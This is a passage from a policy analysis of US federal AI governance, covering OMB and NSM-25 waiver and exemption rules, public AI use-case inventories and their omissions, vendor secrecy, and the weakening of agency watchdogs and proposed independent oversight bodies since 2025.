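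The first ground for a waiver is that a safeguard would itself increase risk. Bias testing can do this. To learn whether a fraud-detection system wrongly flags Black claimants more often than white ones, an agency needs to know the race of the people in its test. If it has never recorded race, it must ask, buy the information or infer it. Each option creates a new store of sensitive data that someone could steal or use for another purpose.

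Some commenters on OMB's draft objected to expanded collection of demographic data for this reason. OMB said it had adjusted the memo to focus on data that agencies could readily access. The final text still required agencies to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, so an agency without the data could face a conflict.

The example justifies a narrow exception. An agency might test the system on volunteers, or have a separate body hold the data and return only the error rates. OMB did not require officers to rule out such alternatives before granting a waiver. The privacy problem is also no reason to skip operator training or monitoring. OMB had already written exceptions into several practices, for instance by accepting that it may be inappropriate to immediately notify the subject of an active investigation, so agencies needed a general waiver power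 in fewer cases.

### Waivers under NSM-25 and M-25-21

The waiver rules in NSM-25's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* were stricter than those in M-24-10 in some respects and looser in others.

| | M-24-10 | NSM-25's framework | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ground | More risk to safety or rights overall | More risk to privacy, civil liberties or safety | Same as M-24-10 |
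| Operational ground | Unacceptable impediment to critical operations | The same, or exceptionally grave damage to national security | Same as M-24-10 |
| Who decides | Chief AI officer | Chief AI officer | Chief AI officer |
| Duration | No end date; yearly certification | Up to one year, renewable | No end date; yearly certification |
| Report | To OMB within 30 days | To the department head and national security adviser within three days | To OMB within 30 days |
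| Public information | Summary of each waiver | Total granted and number active | Summary of each waiver |

The framework limited waivers to one year, but the officer could renew them every year with no maximum, so the limit differed little in practice from M-24-10's yearly certification. The framework also worded the risk ground more loosely. M-24-10 required an increase in risk "overall", which made the officer weigh the harm a safeguard might cause against the harm it would prevent. The framework omitted that word, so an officer could arguably rely on a small increase in one risk. These waivers ended with NSM-25 in June 2026.

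OMB kept M-24-10's waiver rules almost unchanged in M-25-21 but made the principal basis test easier to use. The chief AI officer no longer has to be the one who decides that a listed use is not high-impact. Another "appropriate agency official" can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing. OMB sees the decision only if it asks, although the agency must still publish a summary. OMB also narrowed the presumption that AI is covered. Under M-24-10, it applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed activity. Under M-25-21, it applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, so an agency that decides its AI does not meet that test may never consult the list.

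Early figures suggest that agencies rely on definitions far more than on waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to report on the waivers they grant. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories and that the Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in use. The department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the tool did not need a waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

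By contrast, agencies found that 110 systems on the presumed list were not high-impact, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a third-party database built from the 2025 inventories. They classed 445 as high-impact. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports that the government's full list had 3,611 uses. Many of the 110 decisions may be correct, and the total excludes any unlisted systems that agencies wrongly left out. But the numbers support Toh's concern about definitions more than his concern about waivers.

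### A shared face-matching tool

Suppose that a department with an intelligence office runs one face-matching tool for two teams. Intelligence analysts use it to identify people of interest, and criminal investigators use it to identify suspects. Under M-24-10, the department would have faced these questions:

1. Is the AI a component of a national security system? The shared system supports intelligence activities, so the department could say yes and take both teams' use outside M-24-10. It could also treat the criminal searches separately, since OMB excluded AI only "when it is being used" as such a component. OMB did not say which reading was right for shared systems.
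2. Does the user belong to the intelligence community? The analysts do, so the minimum practices would not bind them even if the answer to the first question was no. The criminal investigators would go on to the next question.
3. Is the match a principal basis for a decision or action? OMB presumed that biometric identification in law enforcement was rights-impacting. The chief AI officer could still decide otherwise, arguing that a match is only a lead and that investigators must find other evidence before an arrest. The weakness in that argument is that a match can determine whom the police investigate at all, and opening an investigation is itself an action.
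4. Should the officer waive any practice? If the tool remained covered, the officer could still decide that testing it for racial differences in accuracy would hold up critical investigations.

The criminal investigators' tool could therefore fall outside the rules under the first or third question, or stay within them with fewer safeguards under the fourth. If the officer relied on the third or fourth, the department had to tell OMB and, unless law or policy prevented it, publish a summary. M-24-10 required no such notice if the department relied on the first. A department that wanted to avoid attention would therefore have had most reason to rely on the first, the exemption with the least certain limits.

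## Secrecy and weak internal oversight

Outsiders can judge how an agency uses exemptions and waivers only if they know which AI systems it runs. The Defense Department and the intelligence community don't have to publish inventories of their AI systems. Other agencies publish inventories but decide what to leave out, within limits that OMB sets.

### What agencies may leave out

For the 2025 inventories, OMB excluded AI in national security systems and most AI used for research. Agencies had to report their other uses to OMB, but could keep a use out of the public version if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy. For example, they could withhold a use covered by an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. If the law protected only some details, the agency had to publish the rest. OMB barred agencies from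 withholding a use because the system was not public-facing, or to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

These limits are tighter than those in OMB's 2023 draft, which asked agencies to report only "to the extent practicable" and made allowances for sensitive law enforcement, national security and "other protected information". The Brennan Center called that wording too broad and vague. It wanted agencies to give OMB a detailed rationale for each omission, and OMB to publish a yearly count of omissions by agency. The 2025 instructions require neither a detailed rationale nor a published count. Agencies mark a use for withholding in a multiple-choice field.

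The Justice Department's early AI inventories show how much agencies could leave out under a loose exception. According to NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a recommendation from the government's AI advisory committee, the department's 2022 disclosure was one page long and listed a single use, an FBI system for analysing crime tips. Neither that page nor the 2023 update mentioned facial recognition, which the FBI had used in criminal investigations for almost a decade. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited agencies' inventories in 2023 and still found that the department had met every requirement. GAO explained that the department had judged the missing uses "sensitive", a decision it could make without outside oversight.

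### Whether disclosure helps adversaries

The Brennan Center proposed that an agency should disclose that a system exists, what it can do, why the agency uses it and which rules restrict it, unless a law or government-wide policy clearly forbids disclosure. Details about individuals and particular investigations could stay secret, and the Center thought inventories were unlikely to contain them. It also argued that an agency should not withhold information already available in press reports, congressional testimony or the agency's own privacy assessments.

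The Center cited local laws on police surveillance as evidence that such disclosure is feasible. By December 2020, fourteen local governments required annual reports on the surveillance technology their police acquired and used. These laws show that legislators considered such reporting workable for police, but not whether criminals learned anything useful from the reports.

The opposing concern is that even a general description can help an adversary. A smuggler who learns that border officers use AI to look for unusual travel bookings can book ordinary ones. For an intelligence agency, the existence of a capability may be the most valuable secret, since a target who knows that analysts can identify people from a certain kind of data will stop producing that data. A complete inventory could also show a foreign government an agency's strengths and gaps.

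The concern is weaker for ordinary policing. NAIAC found it "hard to imagine" a police tool whose mere existence had to be secret, and its law enforcement subcommittee included an assistant police chief from Miami and the head of AI at the defence contractor Palantir. The committee expressly distinguished police from national security agencies, and it would still have protected operational details that could undermine an investigation or endanger someone. The Justice Department has since moved towards the committee's position. The department said on its *AI Inventory* (2025) page that it had favoured partial release over full withholding, and its 2025 inventory lists the FBI's facial recognition.

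In his Federal News Network interview, Toh said the government had produced a "glut" of overclassified information, which left little confidence that agencies would follow classification rules in letter and spirit when deciding what was too sensitive to publish. He credited OMB with telling agencies to release whatever they could about a partly sensitive system. He gave no figures for overclassification, but the Justice Department's early inventories support a similar worry about unclassified law enforcement information.

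### What the latest inventories show

The government now discloses far more AI uses than it did when Toh gave the interview. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was more than double the 2024 total of 1,757, and that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 2025 uses. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the increase probably reflected both new uses and better reporting, along with a large jump at NASA.

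The number of entries is weak evidence of whether agencies identify risky systems consistently. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses, nearly half of the total, according to Government Executive (2026). Its medical work may explain much of that share, but FedScoop found substantial variation in how agencies disclose high-impact uses.

For a deployed high-impact system, the agency must describe potential impacts and state whether it has completed an impact assessment, testing and an independent review. It does not have to publish the assessment or the test results. A reader can therefore learn that an agency tested a face-matching tool, but not how often the tool was wrong. Toh and Dyson had complained in Just Security that inventories were "light on the details that matter", and wanted Congress to make agencies disclose the assessments.

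### Secret inventories under NSM-25

NSM-25 also required inventories, but did not require agencies to publish them. Under its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, each agency had to list its high-impact uses every year, with their purposes, benefits and risks, and send the list to the president's national security adviser. Toh and Ayoub object that agencies did not have to show the list to Congress or give the public any sense of what it contained.

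Oversight officials also had to report on their AI work to the head of their agency at least once a year. Toh and Ayoub say agencies had to publish these reports only to the "greatest extent practicable", and so could withhold evidence of failures. In the framework, that phrase applies to how much of a report officials should write in unclassified form. Agencies had to publish the reports to the greatest extent consistent with law and with protecting "classified or controlled information". This standard was somewhat stricter, since an agency could not withhold material just because publishing it was inconvenient. But the government controls a great deal of unclassified information, so agencies still had wide discretion.

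Toh and Ayoub also argue that, because agencies did not have to report to Congress or an outside body on their compliance, they were "effectively left to regulate themselves". This is largely right, but privacy and civil liberties officers did have to include every AI waiver, with its justification, in the reports they already made under a 2007 law. Those reports go to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The board could have learned from them which safeguards an agency had waived, but it had no equivalent right to the full inventory.

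For high-impact systems, Toh and Ayoub proposed unclassified summaries with links to procurement records and an account of how the agency had managed the risks. They conceded that information revealing intelligence sources and methods might have to stay secret. An agency could disclose that it uses AI to sort satellite images and has tested it in poor weather, without revealing which places the satellites photograph. The proposal is harder to apply to a capability whose existence is secret, and Toh and Ayoub do not explain who would check an agency's claim that it could not safely publish a summary. NSPM-11 has since removed even the secret inventories.

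### The triple black box

Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar and former White House lawyer, calls it a "double black box" when agencies that work in secret use AI that is hard to explain. Toh and Ayoub add the secrecy of the companies that sell the AI and call the result a "triple black box".

Public procurement databases record basic facts about a military AI contract but little about its purpose or whether the product worked. They leave out classified contracts, and when the Pentagon buys through a reseller, the entry may not name the developer. Between 2024 and 2025, the Pentagon also removed contracts for drone and satellite surveillance and for an intelligence-sharing system. About half of its "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts it favours for prototypes, go to groups of companies, and the records don't always show every member or how the members divide the money. The Freedom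 of Information Act offers limited help because it exempts trade secrets and commercial information.

Vendor secrecy can also leave the government uninformed. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, reviewed the worksheets it used to check contractors against its AI principles. It found that contractors tended to omit even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to assess compliance. In September 2025, an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The Army could not control what users could see or do. It says it mitigated the problems immediately, which suggests that internal checks can work when officials have enough access to find a fault.

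Unclassified summaries would reduce government secrecy, but an agency cannot summarise information that a vendor withholds. Toh and Ayoub therefore also want the Pentagon to negotiate rights to the data it needs for audits. Neither measure would make a model's individual outputs easier to explain, although testing can show how often they are wrong.

### Why Toh and Dyson doubt internal watchdogs

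Because so little information is public, oversight depends largely on officials inside the agencies. Toh and Dyson warned in Just Security that M-24-10 could make the chief AI officer a "single point of failure", because the same office promotes AI, applies the safeguards and oversees compliance. Many of these officers also held another post. A chief information officer who wants to modernise an agency's computers with AI, for example, must also question whether the agency needs the AI at all. OMB may have hoped that a single senior official with access to agency leaders would get them to take AI risks seriously, but those leaders also press the official to deliver results.

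Toh and Dyson had little confidence in older oversight offices. By 2024, Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had not published an impact assessment of the department's operations in over a decade. In one of the few it had published, the office approved searches of electronic devices at the border without reasonable suspicion. The department's Privacy Office struggled to enforce privacy training and to oversee purchases of personal data from brokers. Toh and Dyson blamed weak investigative powers, lack of support from leaders and limited access to operational decisions.

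They also compared what the department had asked Congress to give each office for fiscal year 2025, out of a total request of $107 billion:

| Homeland Security office | Request | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | $9.9 million | 0.009% |
| Privacy Office | $18 million | 0.017% |
| Civil Rights and Civil Liberties | $48 million | 0.045% |
| Inspector General | $233 million | 0.22% |

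The figures are funding requests, and a new office with a narrower job needs less money than an inspector general who audits the whole department. Other department staff could also do some of the assessments. But Toh and Dyson argue that the better-funded offices had already failed to keep up. The president's budget sought $70 million for chief AI officers across the government, which Toh and Dyson thought might pay for little more than coordination and advice.

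Inspectors general are watchdogs that Congress placed inside agencies to investigate fraud, waste and abuse. Toh and Dyson said these watchdogs know their agencies deeply, but criticised their poor management, chronic staff shortages and tendency to stick to internal and technical matters. They also said that at least two of the offices, at the National Security Agency and the Social Security Administration, had retaliated against whistleblowers.

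This judgement is too sweeping. Inspectors general exposed the weak privacy policies at Homeland Security's intelligence office and pressed the Small Business Administration over its high-impact AI. Toh's own later report with Ayoub relies on a 2022 audit in which the Defense Department's inspector general found that officials had not set basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable using the Army's augmented reality headset. Inspectors general can evidently audit AI, but a few good audits are not routine supervision of thousands of systems.

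### The watchdogs since 2025

The offices Toh and Dyson considered weak in 2024 have since lost staff and independence. *Denouncing Into the Void* (Cuéllar Torres, Horan and Isacson, 2026) reports that on 21 March 2025, hundreds of employees at three Homeland Security oversight offices learned that the administration was firing them. The three were the civil rights office and the offices of the ombudsmen for immigration detention and for citizenship services. The department said the offices obstructed immigration enforcement and often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations" (Government Executive, 2025).

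After three human rights organisations sued, the department said that the offices would stay open with far fewer people. The civil rights office would have a head, 20 full-time employees and one person to write reports, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported Trump fires nearly all DHS civil rights and civil liberties employees*. The detention ombudsman, which once employed around 100 people, would have five to seven. In February 2026, 22 Democratic members of Congress said the civil rights office's staff had fallen by 85 percent. A judge paused the lawsuit for settlement talks that August, according to *Settlement Talks Stay Groups' Case Challenging DHS Oversight Office Closures* (Mealey's, 2026).

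Meanwhile, the department used more AI. It reported 158 active uses for 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For 2025, it reported 238 deployed uses, 86 of them in law enforcement, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement nearly doubled its total, according to Briefly's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*. The civil rights office therefore has to oversee more systems with far fewer staff.

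In January 2025, Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the officials who had sued.

In January 2025 Trump also fired three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and in May a judge declared their dismissals void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission.

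On 29 June, the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling for Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). That probably weakens the board members' case, although the board reviews programmes and gives advice rather than regulating businesses as the commission does. In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the court to side with the board.

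Beth Williams, the board's remaining member, said in 2025 that staff were continuing projects the members had approved while they had a quorum. The board could still publish staff reports as long as it had one member to approve them. But a president who can dismiss the other members can also influence what the board examines next, and a single member now decides what it publishes.

### What the proposed remedies would fix

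Toh and Dyson wanted agencies that invest heavily in AI to make the chief AI officer a standalone post, as the health and justice departments had done. This would remove the conflict with a second job, but the officer would still have the conflicting duties of promoting AI and policing it. A more complete solution would give the power to grant waivers to someone with no duty to increase AI adoption.

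They also asked OMB to review each agency every year and perhaps publish scorecards on the quality of its inventory, how often its AI harmed rights or safety, and how quickly it responded. Congress and the public could then compare agencies, but a careful agency that finds and reports its mistakes could score worse than one that never looks for them. OMB would need to check for unreported incidents, but it answers to a president who may want faster adoption. This could also limit how OMB uses its influence over budgets.

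Toh and Dyson argued that, in the longer term, Congress should create the chief AI officers' offices by statute, which could protect them from changes of leadership and give them power to investigate. They acknowledged that a statute was no "panacea". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes that Homeland Security has since cut the detention ombudsman's staff even though the law establishing the office remained in force. Legal status helped opponents challenge the closures in court, but it did not keep experienced investigators in their jobs. To protect an office's work, Congress would also have to specify minimum staffing or particular duties, and someone would have to enforce those requirements.

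### An independent authority for national security AI

The most ambitious remedy came from Toh and Dyson's colleagues Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union. Their Just Security article, *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, proposed an independent authority modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Congress could expand the board or create a new body. The authority would cover all AI in national security systems and review each system from the decision to deploy it onwards. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

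Patel and Toomey acknowledged the board's weaknesses. Its mandate covers counterterrorism, which could leave out AI used against protesters or in counterintelligence. Only the chair works full time, and vacancies have often prevented the board from operating. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist. Since its creation in 2007 it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments.

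Their proposed authority would correct many of these faults. All its members would work full time, with more technical staff and a committee of outside experts. Agencies would have to notify it of existing and planned systems, and it would have access to training data, test results and the models. It could seek subpoenas through the attorney general for information held by vendors, and it would have to press for declassification of its reports. These powers would address both government and vendor secrecy, which unclassified summaries could not do.

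But a new body could have the same weaknesses that have mattered most since 2025. Patel and Toomey did not propose protecting its members from dismissal, and after the Slaughter decision the courts might not uphold such a protection. The president could also leave seats empty, and Congress could underfund the staff. The attorney general, who serves the president, could decline to issue a subpoena. Even with every seat filled and enough staff, the body could only recommend that an agency stop using a system.

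A president has less power over GAO because it works for Congress. Toh and Ayoub want the leaders of the armed services committees to ask GAO to review the Defense Department's safeguards, and they want Congress to hire more technical experts. GAO's findings on the FBI's facial recognition suggest that such reviews can uncover serious failures. But GAO also approved the Justice Department's incomplete inventory, which shows that even an independent auditor needs a strict rule to audit against.
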